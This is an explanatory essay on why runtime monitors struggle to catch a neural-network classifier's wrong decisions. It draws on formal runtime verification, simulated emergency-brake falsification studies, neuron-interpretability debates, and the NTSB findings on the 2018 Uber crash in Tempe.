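# Why runtime checks miss a neural network's wrong decisions

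## What a runtime monitor checks and what a learned classifier does

A runtime monitor watches a system while it runs and raises an alarm or intervenes when the system breaks a stated property. Robots and autonomous vehicles already carry them. In a car with such a monitor, the camera may feed a deep neural network, a program that has learned from example images to identify what is in front of the car. If a person steps off the kerb and the network labels that part of the image "background", the car keeps its speed. Every program is still running as written, the camera image is clear, and no sensor reports a fault. The monitor therefore does not react unless its designers gave it another way to detect the person.

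Whether designers can do that for an image classifier depends on what a monitor actually checks and on what a classifier actually computes.

### Traces, properties and verdicts

Runtime verification checks a running system's observable behaviour against a stated property. Model checking, a related technique, explores every behaviour of a model of the system in advance. Runtime verification covers less because it examines only the current execution, but it works even when the system's internals are unknown.

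*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, describes runtime monitoring in terms of a trace, a property and a verdict. The trace is the sequence of observations, and the property is a statement about the whole trace. After each step the monitor outputs "true", "false" or, if the observations so far don't settle whether the property holds, "?". In one example, a system emits the signal p for an unknown number of steps, then either r or e once, then p forever. The letter e marks an error, and the property is "no error ever occurs". The verdict is "?" as long as only p has appeared. An e changes it to "false", and an r changes it to "true" because in this system no error can follow an r. Once the monitor has output "true" or "false", no later observation changes the verdict.

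The classical setting assumes that the monitor can observe everything the property refers to. Bollig drops this assumption for most of the notes. In one small example, a system emits p at every step. An error may occur at some step, but the observer can't see it, and the system goes on emitting p. No monitor can therefore tell a run with the error from a run without it. If the designer changes the system so that an r eventually follows every error, an observer who sees the r can work out that an error happened earlier.

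Monitors in safety engineering mostly check safety properties. A safety property states that something bad never happens, and its violation shows up at a definite moment. Formally, if an infinite trace *w* breaks the property, then *w* has some finite beginning *u* such that every possible continuation of *u* breaks it too. "The car never hits an obstacle" is a safety property because after a collision, no later driving can make the statement true again. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens ("the car reaches its destination"), and no finite stretch of driving can refute it. A monitor for a safety property can report a violation conclusively, but on an open-ended run it usually can't confirm that the property holds, only that it has seen no violation yet.

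For properties of physical quantities, engineers often use signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language that Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004. It differs from older temporal logics in two ways, as the review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains: it applies to continuous signals, such as the distance from a robot to the nearest obstacle, and it can state time limits in numbers. Here is one formula:

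G (dist(*t*) > 0)

The formula G (dist(*t*) > 0) means that the distance to the obstacle is always greater than zero, so there is no collision. G stands for "globally", meaning at all times, and dist(*t*) is the distance at time *t*. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) uses an equivalent formula as the requirement for a simulated car. An engineer can add a time window and a margin. For example, G₍₀,T₎ (dist(*t*) ≥ 5) requires a distance of at least five metres throughout the first *T* seconds.

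STL also defines a number, called robustness, that measures how far a trace is from breaking the formula. For "the distance is always greater than zero", robustness is the smallest distance during the run. A drive with a closest approach of three metres scores 3, and one with a closest approach of ten centimetres scores 0.1. Both satisfy the property, but the second came much closer to breaking it.

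The formula doesn't specify where dist(*t*) comes from. A simulator can supply the exact value, but a real car has to measure it, for instance with a radar. If the value came from the same camera network that classified the pedestrian as background, the monitor would evaluate the formula correctly and raise no alarm.

### How a network arrives at a label

A classifier is a function that takes an input, here an image, and returns a label from a fixed list. Engineers collect images with their correct labels, and a learning algorithm uses these examples, rather than a hand-written rule, to select the function. In a neural network, selecting the function means setting the weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes the result through a simple non-linear step, often one that replaces negative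 values with zero. After many layers, the network outputs one raw score for each label.

A last step, the softmax function, turns the raw scores *x*₁, *x*₂, … into positive numbers that add up to one:

softmax(*x*)ᵢ = exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ)

The class with the largest result becomes the label, and people usually call that largest result the network's confidence. The missed pedestrian might look like this, with invented raw scores:

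| Class | Raw score | Softmax | Softmax after dividing the raw scores by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| background | 5 | 0.976 | 0.688 |
| pedestrian | 1 | 0.018 | 0.181 |
| car | 0 | 0.007 | 0.130 |

Temperature scaling is a standard adjustment that divides the raw scores by a constant before the softmax. It keeps the label the same but changes the confidence a good deal. The arithmetic alone doesn't establish whether the chance that this patch really is background is 98% or 69%. To find out, somebody has to compare the scores with how often the network is right.

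That comparison goes by the name of calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the predictions to which it gives a score of 0.9, nine in ten are correct, and likewise for every other score. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, stresses that one can measure this only over a whole set of predictions, since a single prediction is just right or wrong. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts *N* predictions into bins *B*ᵢ by score and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, giving larger bins more weight:

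ECE = Σᵢ (|*B*ᵢ| / *N*) · |acc(*B*ᵢ) − conf(*B*ᵢ)|

There is no particular reason to expect a trained network to be calibrated. Each training example gives the correct class a target of 1 and every other class a target of 0. The usual training objective pushes scores towards 1 and does not account for the overconfidence this produces in wrong predictions.

How overconfident a network is depends on the network and on the images. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern deep networks were much more overconfident than earlier ones, and proposed temperature scaling to correct this. According to the literature review in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Minderer and colleagues later found that vision transformers, a newer type of network, tend to be better calibrated than older convolutional networks on data like their training data. So it is too strong to say, without qualification,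 that neural networks are overconfident on familiar images.

A network can give wrong answers high scores on unfamiliar images. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then tested it on 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of them, the network gave some digit a score between 0.95 and 1.

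Even perfect calibration wouldn't ensure that a monitor catches the missed pedestrian. Valdenegro-Toro describes a degenerate classifier that attaches the same confidence to every prediction, equal to its overall accuracy. If it is right 95% of the time and always outputs 0.95, its calibration error is zero. But a monitor can't use that score to detect errors, because the missed pedestrian gets 0.95 like every other prediction.

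### Ground truth, faults and corner cases

Ground truth is what is actually in the scene. During testing, engineers have labels that record it, so they can measure the error rate, which is the fraction of test images the network classifies incorrectly. A low error rate is good evidence that the network will do well on average on similar images, but engineers can't use it to identify which new images the network will misclassify.

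Cheng and colleagues treat the lack of ground-truth labels on the road as the main difference between monitoring perception and ordinary runtime verification. In many systems, the monitor can read the state it needs and use the measured value as the ground truth. A perception system is needed because that value isn't available, so a monitor can't directly detect when the system misses an object, reports one that isn't there, or gets an object's class or size wrong. The monitor must rely on indirect evidence, such as a second type of sensor, the laws of physics, consistency between frames, or the inner workings of the network.

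It helps to separate a wrong prediction from two more familiar kinds of trouble. In a program fault, the software departs from what its designers specified, say by reading the wrong memory cell or missing a deadline. A sensor fault is a failure of the measuring device, such as a camera that returns black frames. With a wrong prediction, the code carries out every multiplication and addition correctly on a perfectly good image, and the label is still false. An engineer who reads the code will find no faulty line about pedestrians, since the code has no line about pedestrians at all. What the network has learned about them sits in its weights, spread over a very large number of values. (The boundary with sensor faults does blur: a slightly noisy camera may cause the wrong prediction.)

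The car industry has separate standards for the two situations. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards from insufficient specification or performance, and excludes faults that ISO 26262 already covers. BSI, the British standards body, describes its subject as "hazardous behavior in the absence of faults", which fits the missed pedestrian.

Engineers tend to call such an image a corner case, but Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, found no agreed definition of the term in the driving literature. Many definitions rely on examples and depend on what people find difficult. One lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some automated driving systems on the market operate only in traffic jams. Schmidt and colleagues instead propose defining a corner case as an observation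 that has almost no probability under the distribution of the training examples. Under this definition, an image stops being a corner case once engineers add images like it to the training set.

That definition is based on rarity, but a network may handle a rare image well. For monitoring, the more useful sense is a rare input, or a rare combination of conditions, that a generally accurate classifier gets wrong. Dreossi and colleagues use the term in much this way, for an isolated misclassification among correct predictions.

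### Rules, training data and a claim in three parts

Engineers can build a monitor in two different ways. A rule-based monitor checks measured quantities against rules that engineers have written. A typical rule requires that the car can always stop before it reaches the obstacle ahead. The monitor takes the distance to the obstacle from one sensor and the car's speed from another, calculates the braking distance and compares the two distances. At 15 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, the braking distance is just under 19 metres, so an obstacle at 18 metres triggers the alarm. The rule would be the same whether a neural network or a human driver controlled the car.

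A data-based monitor learns from the training data what is normal and flags unusual inputs or network behaviour. It may examine the image before the network processes it, the values inside the network, or the final scores. One design records the lowest and highest value that each monitored unit reached during training and raises an alarm when a new image pushes a unit outside that range. Data-based monitors don't require anyone to define a pedestrian, but their alarms indicate only that something is unusual, not that the network's decision is wrong. They also depend on the same training data as the networks they monitor.

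The names for the two kinds come from *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021). The paper, from the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse, mainly reports tests of three data-based monitors. Its background section makes a three-part claim about why such monitors are useful.

1. In some corner cases a learned component makes a wrong decision that creates a hazard, and neither the logic of the code nor the sensor readings let anyone check that decision.
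2. A rule-based monitor is an option if engineers have a redundant source of observation and have stated the safety property correctly.
3. Both conditions are hard to meet for image classification. A redundant source is difficult to find, and it is "not apparent" how to express a safety property about a prediction.

A redundant observation source is a second way of learning the same fact, with errors that differ from those of the first. In the stopping rule above, the distance sensor is the redundant source, because it detects an obstacle however the camera network classifies the image. To confirm the label "pedestrian", the monitor would need another source that can recognise pedestrians. According to Ferreira and colleagues, external sensors and software usually can't do this without machine learning.

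*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a later survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), gives an example that shows why the property is hard to express. For an industrial robot, "do not collide with a human" can be checked by comparing the braking distance with a laser's distance reading. But a car's emergency brake should stop for a pedestrian and only slow the car a little for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal can't distinguish a pedestrian from a vehicle. A rule that stops the car for everything would be easy to write but would make the car nearly useless.

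The paper words its claim cautiously. It refers to "some" corner cases and says that "in most cases" nobody could develop a redundant classification mechanism. For the point about corner cases, it cites Dreossi and colleagues, whose evidence comes from simulated cars.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), whose experiment concerns runway detection during landing, repeats the second and third parts. It accepts that monitors can treat a learned component as a black box and check it through redundant observations, but finds this particularly difficult in computer vision, where deep networks have no straightforward alternative. It also criticizes rules about neuron values more bluntly than the 2021 paper, calling them "opaque and uninformative from a system safety perspective". Jérémie Guiochet co-wrote both papers,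 so the repetition is stronger evidence that one research group has kept its view than that outside researchers agree.

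## A simulated emergency brake whose classifier misses a car

Ferreira and colleagues claim that some wrong decisions leave nothing to check in the code or the sensor readings. They cite only one work for this claim, a study of simulated cars by Dreossi and colleagues that appeared at a conference in 2017 and in a longer journal version in 2019. The study contains no monitor. Dreossi and colleagues searched for driving situations to find out whether a mistake by an image classifier can make a whole car fail. Engineers call this kind of search falsification. It takes a model of a system and a property written in signal temporal logic, and looks for an input for which the property fails.

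The number of possible inputs makes the system hard to test. A colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible pictures, and the car's speed and distance also vary. No one has a formula that identifies the pictures with a car in them either, so a tool can't test whether "the classifier is correct". Dreossi and colleagues got round this by stating a property of the car as a whole, which concerns its distance to the obstacle and not the classifier's labels.

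### The braking model

In the first simulation, a car with an automatic emergency brake approaches a stationary vehicle. Radar measures the gap between them, but only up to 30 metres. Beyond 30 metres, the brake relies on a camera and an image classifier. If the classifier detects an obstacle, the controller goes into a warning mode.

The controller has four modes. It chooses between them using the time to collision and related safety indices, which it computes from the car's speed, the obstacle's speed, the gap and the classifier's output. In safe mode, nobody needs to brake. In warning mode, the driver should brake, and if the driver doesn't, the controller moves to braking mode and slows the car itself. In collision mitigation mode, the controller can no longer avoid a crash, so it applies the brakes fully to limit the damage.

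As in the previous section, the property is that the gap always stays above zero. Each run starts at a speed between 0 and 40 miles per hour and a gap between 0 and 60 metres. When the gap starts above 30 metres, the classifier is at first the car's only source of information about the obstacle.

### A perfect classifier and an always-wrong one

Dreossi and colleagues first simulated the car with an imaginary classifier that is always right and radar that is exact at any distance. This gave them U⁺, the set of starting points, each a speed and a distance to the obstacle, from which the car avoids a collision. Some starting points fall outside U⁺ because a fast car that starts very close to the obstacle will hit it however good its perception is.

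They then simulated the car with a classifier that is always wrong, which gave a second, smaller set of safe starting points, U⁻. The starting points that are in the first set and not in the second make up the region of uncertainty:

region of uncertainty = U⁺ \ U⁻

From a starting point in this region, the car stops in time with the perfect classifier and crashes with the always-wrong one. From any other starting point, the car either avoids the obstacle with both classifiers or hits it with both, so the search for dangerous misclassifications can skip those points. Finding the region takes little computation because each run needs only two numbers and no pictures.

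No real network is wrong about everything, so the region doesn't show that a real network will cause a crash. The next step was to find out whether an actual classifier makes mistakes in the region.

### Finding pictures that the network gets wrong

Dreossi and colleagues tested AlexNet and Inception-v3, two well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. A generator made the test pictures by placing a car on a photograph of a desert road. Three numbers between 0 and 1 set the car's sideways position (0 is left, 1 is right), its distance from the camera, and the picture's brightness.

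Three numbers are far easier to search than 1.8 million. To cover the range evenly, they took 1,000 points from what mathematicians call a lattice sequence. With *m* points in total, point number *i* is

(*i*/*m*, {*i*α₁}, {*i*α₂})

where α₁ and α₂ are irrational numbers and the curly brackets mean "keep only the part after the decimal point". Points chosen at random tend to clump and leave gaps, while these spread out quickly and evenly. For each point, the generator made the picture, the network classified it, and the researchers recorded whether it had found the car. Interpolating between the 1,000 results then gave a map of where each network was likely to fail.

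The maps only roughly matched the networks. On 300 randomly chosen pictures, the map for AlexNet gave a different result from AlexNet about 9% of the time, and the map for Inception-v3 differed from its network about 17% of the time. That is accurate enough for choosing which pictures to try, as long as the real network then classifies them in the simulation.

AlexNet's map showed that the network tended to find the car in either of the two lanes and to miss it in the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues suspected that the training photographs included too few cars in that position. Inception-v3 found more of the cars, but it had one isolated miss within a cluster of correct answers.

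The last step combines the two halves of the search. A starting point in the region of uncertainty fixes the distance in the picture (in this generator 40 metres corresponds to 0.2), and the search uses the map to choose a sideways position and a brightness at which the network may fail. A collision in the resulting run is a counterexample. Otherwise, the region shrinks and the search continues until it finds one or runs out of time, though failing to find one doesn't prove that the car is safe.

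### The collisions

The search found counterexamples for AlexNet. The table lists three of them and two runs in which Dreossi and colleagues moved the obstacle sideways in the picture without changing the speed or the gap. The brightness is 0.2 in all five.

| Starting speed | Starting gap | Sideways position | Robustness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | 0.5 (middle) | −24.60 | collision |
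| 27 mph | 45 m | 0.5 (middle) | −23.86 | collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | 1.0 (right) | 9.09 | no collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | 0.5 (middle) | −24.38 | collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | 0.0 (left) | 12.41 | no collision |

A robustness of 9.09 means that the car came no closer than about nine metres to the obstacle. The value can be negative because the simulated car can pass through the obstacle, so −23.86 means that it got almost 24 metres beyond.

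The two runs at 27 miles per hour are the most useful result in the study. The car, speed, gap and brightness are the same in both, and only the obstacle's horizontal position in the picture differs. That difference changes the classifier's output, so one run ends in a collision and the other in a stop with nine metres to spare.

Not every candidate led to a crash. Runs that started at 28 mph and 50 metres, 24 mph and 35 metres, and 25 mph and 45 metres all ended safely, and the smallest gap in each was between 7 and 10 metres. Dreossi and colleagues mark these as benign misclassifications.

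### The radar ought to have helped

Dreossi and colleagues do not explain why the radar fails to prevent these collisions. As the gap shrinks from 40 metres to zero, the radar starts to measure it at 30 metres, which should leave plenty of room to stop. With the brakes assumed for the stopping rule in the previous section, which slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 16 metres from 31 miles per hour.

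The robustness values suggest that the car may never have braked in the three collisions. In the first, it travelled 40 metres to the obstacle and 24.6 metres beyond it, which would take 5.8 seconds at its starting speed. The same calculation gives 5.7 seconds for the second collision and 5.8 for the third. The runs had different speeds and gaps, but their times would agree this closely if every simulation lasted equally long and the car never braked. Perhaps this controller needed the camera's early warning to enter braking mode at all. This is only an inference from three numbers, and some other feature of the model may be responsible.

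If the radar was measuring the gap correctly while the car drove on, a separate monitor with a simple stopping rule would have raised an alarm before the collision, without needing the classifier's output. Below 30 metres, then, the simulated car has a sensor reading that exposes the mistake. Ferreira and colleagues cite the experiment for a claim that it fits only between 30 and 60 metres.

Inception-v3's isolated mistake did not affect the results. The picture corresponds to a gap of 4.88 metres, well inside the range of the radar, where the controller doesn't use the classifier. Dreossi and colleagues found exactly the same collisions as with a perfect classifier. In both cases, a car starting from that distance hits the obstacle at any speed between 4 and 40 miles per hour.

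The classifier's error rate is a poor measure of danger. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) argue in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* that "not all misclassifications are made equal" and that engineers should look for the ones that break a property of the whole system. One of their figures shows two images that Inception-v3 misclassifies. In the first, the other vehicle is too far away to be a hazard. In the second, it is slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough that the mistake could violate the required safe distance. A monitor that caught only the first mistake would have the same detection rate as one that caught only the second, but it would be much less useful.

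### A network that misses cows

In the second simulation the brake depends on the camera alone. Dreossi and colleagues modified a driving simulator from the online school Udacity so that the car follows a fixed route and a small neural network controls the braking. The network sorts pictures into "cow" and "not cow". When it detects a cow, the car brakes until it stops.

They trained the network on 800 road pictures and held back 200 for validation, of which it classified 95% correctly. They then varied the cow's sideways position by up to four metres either way, its rotation, and the amount of red in the picture. As with the cars, the misses were spread unevenly, with a cluster in one corner of the range and an isolated miss elsewhere. In most of the simulations they ran with the misclassified pictures, the car hit the cow, though they give no count.

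The cluster explains how a network with 95% accuracy can fail so badly. The cow keeps its position, rotation and colour while the car approaches, so if those conditions are in the cluster, the network will probably miss the cow in one picture after another. If each picture instead had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the chance of five misses in a row would be about three in ten million. A single miss would then hardly matter, because the network would probably detect the cow in the next picture.

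An obvious remedy is to retrain the network on the failures. In the 2018 paper, also about an emergency brake in the Udacity simulator, Dreossi and colleagues propose using the misclassified pictures that lead the whole car to fail, both to make the network more accurate and to gain more assurance in the system around it.

### What a monitor could have checked

Both simulations show that a misclassification can cause a collision in a car that otherwise works, but they do not test whether a monitor could have detected the error. Ferreira and colleagues go further, writing that such decisions "cannot be verified by inspecting the code logic or the sensor values". That claim needs a separate argument, which the simulations illustrate but do not prove.

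In one of the two runs at 27 miles per hour, AlexNet has just missed the car when the gap is 45 metres. At that same gap in both runs, a hypothetical monitor may examine anything on board.

If a runtime check repeated the program's operations, it would confirm both results, because AlexNet puts every picture through the same series of operations and carried them out correctly both times.

A runtime check could also examine the picture. The two pictures differ only in the car's horizontal position. Both are the right size and contain only permitted pixel values, and their brightness is the same, so a test for a broken camera or a corrupted file will accept both.

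Checking the safety property doesn't help either. The gap is above zero in both runs at 45 metres and would still be above zero at one metre, so the property isn't violated until the collision. Robustness does fall before then, so a monitor could react to a shrinking gap, but it would need a measurement of the gap, and the radar doesn't reach 45 metres.

What differs between the runs is whether the label agrees with the scene. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the error of a network in a form that makes this plain. Let *N*(*x*) be the label that the network gives to an input *x*, *f*(*x*) the correct label, and *p*(*x*) the probability of meeting that input in operation. The error is then

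*G* = Σₓ [*N*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)] · *p*(*x*)

where the square bracket counts as 1 if the labels differ and as 0 if they agree. A monitor on the road has *x*, and it has *N*(*x*) along with every intermediate value in the network. It does not have *f*(*x*). The code and the pixels are on one side of the comparison, and the monitor needs something on the other.

Consider a classifier with two labels, "car" and "no car". If a monitor could examine the picture and the network and raise an alarm exactly when the label was wrong, reversing the label at every alarm would produce a classifier that never makes a mistake. So a perfect monitor of this kind is at least as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

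When there are many labels, a real monitor can detect that "cow" is wrong without identifying the animal. It can also be useful even if it misses some errors and raises some false alarms. But it can only work by estimating the ground truth a second time, or by estimating how likely the first estimate is to be right. Bensalem and colleagues similarly argue that when a learned system has only example data, its monitor must predict from the examples whether the current input is safe, and that some of its predictions will be wrong.

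The statement about sensor values is too strong if taken literally. A person could easily find the car in the picture that AlexNet got wrong, so the pixels do contain the evidence. Engineers use a neural network for this job because nobody has managed to write a simple rule that extracts that evidence.

### If engineers could read the network

The statement about code logic seemed safer in 2021 than it does now, because most researchers then thought that a network's individual neurons had no clear meaning. In the best-known example, a neuron in InceptionV1, an older relative of the Inception-v3 network in the braking study, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. As late as 2023, Bensalem and colleagues wrote that neurons lack the clear meaning that variables have in an ordinary program. If that is wrong and engineers can read what a network has learned, they may also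 be able to inspect its logic and find the mistake.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that it is wrong. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the retrained network. For Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata puts the share of neurons with one main job at roughly 90%, counting positive and negative activations separately.

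Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result at Anthropic by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to a language model's output, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

Others are less convinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In the same summary, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. The volume of material is also a problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a language model has to keep for each piece of text so that its predictions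 stay almost the same. Across 23 open models, larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

The objection is strongest if Cammarata is right, the result carries over to the networks in cars, and an engineer has an accurate description of every neuron in the braking system's classifier.

The description might show the engineer a faulty rule, such as a group of neurons that detects a car only if it is in a lane. Dreossi and colleagues inferred a weakness of this kind from 1,000 test pictures, but an engineer who read the network might find it faster and explain it better. The description might also reveal a spurious cue. According to the *Media Monitor* summary, Cammarata now attributes the cat-and-car neuron to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts. A braking system that relied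 on such a neuron might stop for things that are not cars, and an engineer who knew about the V shape could add training pictures to correct it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned language models, which is some evidence that this kind of audit works on such models.

All this is work that engineers can do before the car is on the road. During a drive, the monitor has to decide whether the scene in front of it contains a car, and here the description is much less help. A complete description of the network is complete knowledge of *N*. An error is a mismatch between *N*(*x*) and *f*(*x*), and *f* is a fact about the road. (Formal proofs about networks have the same limit, since they too concern what the network outputs for a stated set of inputs.)

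Suppose the engineer knows that the network misses cars in the middle of the road in dark pictures, and wants a monitor to raise an alarm in just those cases. The monitor can measure darkness from the pixels, but it must also detect the car in the middle of the road, which the network failed to do. It could instead raise an alarm for every dark picture. That would catch these misses, but it would also raise false alarms on every empty road at dusk.

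A monitor that reads individual neurons can miss the car too. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well written descriptions predict a neuron's behaviour in a language model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay. Given the description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is impressive, but the description only predicts the neuron's activity. If a "car" neuron stays inactive for cars in the middle of the road, a good description will predict that, and a monitor that reads the neuron will find the same value as for an empty road. With the V-shaped cue, the neuron is active for both a cat and a car, so the monitor can't tell from its activity alone which of them is there.

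Reading the network could catch a mistake as it happens if the early layers still carry traces of the car that the later layers discard. A monitor that read the right neurons could then find evidence of a car in a picture that the network had labelled "no car". The argument above doesn't rule out such a monitor, and it would be more useful than existing monitors that look for unusual neuron values. But it would be a second car detector working from the same picture, so if the car is barely visible in the dark, both may miss it. To find out how often that happens, engineers would again need pictures for which they already know the right answer.

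## The Uber crash in Tempe and Waymo's passing of school buses

Real automated cars usually carry more sensors than the simulated ones in the previous section, so engineers can check a label against more data. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, had both detected her more than five seconds before the crash.

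The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of how the software labelled the woman and the path it predicted for her.

### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m., the woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, approached in the right-hand lane at about 44 miles per hour. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

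| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | stays where it is |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays where it is |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays where it is |
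| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

"Other" was the label for an unknown object. The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian.

The changes of label mattered because the software predicted an object's movement from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to keep driving along that lane. When the label changed, the software treated the object as new and ignored its history. An object newly labelled "other" had no goal either, so the software expected it to stay where it was.

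At 4.2 seconds, for example, the label changed from "other" to "vehicle". The software had no history for this new vehicle and predicted that it would stay still. By 3.9 seconds the software had a short history under that label and predicted that the vehicle would drive along the left lane. Then the label changed again. Both predictions placed the object in the next lane, out of the car's way, so neither would trigger braking.

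The woman had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact, and 2.4 seconds later she was partly in the car's lane. The left lane is 13.6 feet (4.1 metres) wide, so she was moving sideways at roughly 1.7 metres per second, a brisk walk. A vehicle driving along the lane would hardly move sideways. The sensors had measured the positions that showed her sideways movement, but the software kept discarding them.

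A correct label might have been enough to save her. The software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could still use their observed speed to predict that they would cross, but only if the label "pedestrian" stayed the same from one moment to the next.

### The delay and the disabled brake

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently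 and unnecessarily.

When the second was over, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed it to slow the car gradually and sound an alert in that situation, rather than brake hard just to soften the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking system used a radar and a camera to detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system should take priority, and kept Volvo's system on while its own software was driving.

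Volvo simulated how its automatic braking system would have responded in 20 versions of the crash, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. The system detected the woman on a collision course from 50 metres away, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour.

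These results come from the brake's manufacturer, and the simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally. At the car's speed, 50 metres is about 2.5 seconds from impact, but the woman becomes visible in the video from Uber's forward camera only about 2 seconds before impact. Volvo's camera might also have detected her later than the simulation assumed.

Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed greatly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Volvo's systems "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash, which seems about right.

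### The operator and the company

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention, not the software. The operator failed to watch the road because of a personal phone, which was streaming a television show during the trip. The operator looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up with about 1 second left. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to react in time.

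The investigators also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It had no safety division and rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras pointed at its operators. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

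Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, but did not design its software to account for them.

### What a monitor could have caught

A monitor that checked only whether the sensors were working would have raised no alarm. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier. Radar and lidar had both detected an object that was really there, and only its label was wrong.

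The stopping rule described earlier might have worked, because it applies to obstacles regardless of their label. When lidar placed the woman partly in the car's lane, 1.5 seconds before impact, she was about 27 metres away, judging by the recorded speeds. If the monitor assumed, as before, that the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, the car would need about 32 metres to stop, so the monitor would raise an alarm immediately.

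It is less clear whether that would have been early enough. Police tests found that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on this road, which gives a braking distance of about 21 metres. The remaining 6 metres would allow about 0.3 seconds for the brakes to reach full force. The NTSB estimated more cautiously that a human driver would have had to brake fully about 2 seconds before impact to stop in time. But the car could have missed her without stopping completely, and in Volvo's simulations, braking that began 1.4 seconds before impact was usually enough.

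Such a monitor would have overruled a plan that the software treated as safe. At 1.5 seconds the software had also detected an object in the lane, but it predicted that the object would stay still and planned to steer around it to the right, the direction in which the woman was walking.

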